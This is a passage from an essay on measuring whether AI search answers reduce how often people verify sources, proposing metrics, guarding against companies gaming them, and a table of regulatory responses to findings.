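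Companies can also publish usage figures voluntarily. Anthropic has published data on approvals and interruptions without exposing individual users, though it chooses what to release and can stop at any time. For search, a useful minimum would be the share of answers after which people open a source, the share after which they only preview one, and the number of errors they report. The definitions would have to stay the same between releases.

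### Measuring without creating a bad target

Once a regulator rewards an indicator, companies may improve the indicator without improving checking. A company could raise the number of clicks by making its answers vaguer or by using links that open AI Mode, like those Google tested in September. Counting only visits to outside pages would exclude those links, but companies could still gain clicks from vaguer answers. Results on planted errors are harder to fake, especially if outsiders choose the questions, so regulators should give them more weight than clicks.

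Companies could also force people to check, for example by making them open a source before reading an answer. That would waste time on easy questions and might teach people to click without reading. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns, as Cursor's developers do, against asking people too often, but it still recommends some friction so that they consider flagged decisions carefully. A system can address both concerns by interrupting people rarely and only for serious matters, such as a payment to a stranger or a combination of medicines.

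A decline in checking may also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't count it as a loss of empowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. For search answers, one can estimate how much the lost checks mattered. If 9 percent of answers are wrong, people check 12 percent of them and each check catches 80 percent of errors, then 8.1 percent of answers contain an uncaught error. If checking halves to 6 percent, that share rises only to 8.6 percent. The company could offset this by cutting its error rate from 9 percent to about 8.5 percent.

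That calculation assumes that people check answers at random. If they mostly check answers about medicine or money, a decline in checking could do much more harm. With less checking, fewer people would also report errors. Analysts should therefore look separately at serious questions and at error reports before deciding that a decline is harmless.

### What each finding should lead to

Companies and regulators should agree on their responses before they see the results, because they can always find a reason to ignore an unwelcome result. A single signal on a chart should prompt a second measurement, and the response should then depend on what else has changed.

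| Confirmed finding | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| People check less, but fewer errors get through and those on serious questions are no more common | Keep the design and continue measuring |
| People check less, and more errors get through | Stop expanding the feature for the affected questions and try the earlier design again |
| People open sources as often but catch fewer errors | Find out whether the links support the claims, then whether people can judge the sources |
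| Regular users do worse than the holdback group even after practice on the old page | Offer training, and keep enough skilled people to audit the system |
| The company changes its definitions or withholds the data | Have a regulator request the records and fund an outside panel |

For people who oversee AI as part of their job, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests regular exercises without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. It also suggests that the person who reviews the AI's output should not benefit from approving it. These measures take working time, so they make more sense for a doctor or a safety engineer than for someone looking up the date of Mother's Day.

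When a company brings back an earlier design, it should first restore it for a random half of the affected users. If they soon check more than the other half, the newer design was probably discouraging them from checking. If they still don't check more after several months, the cause may be lost skill or a shortage of good sources, and the company will need to do more than change the layout.
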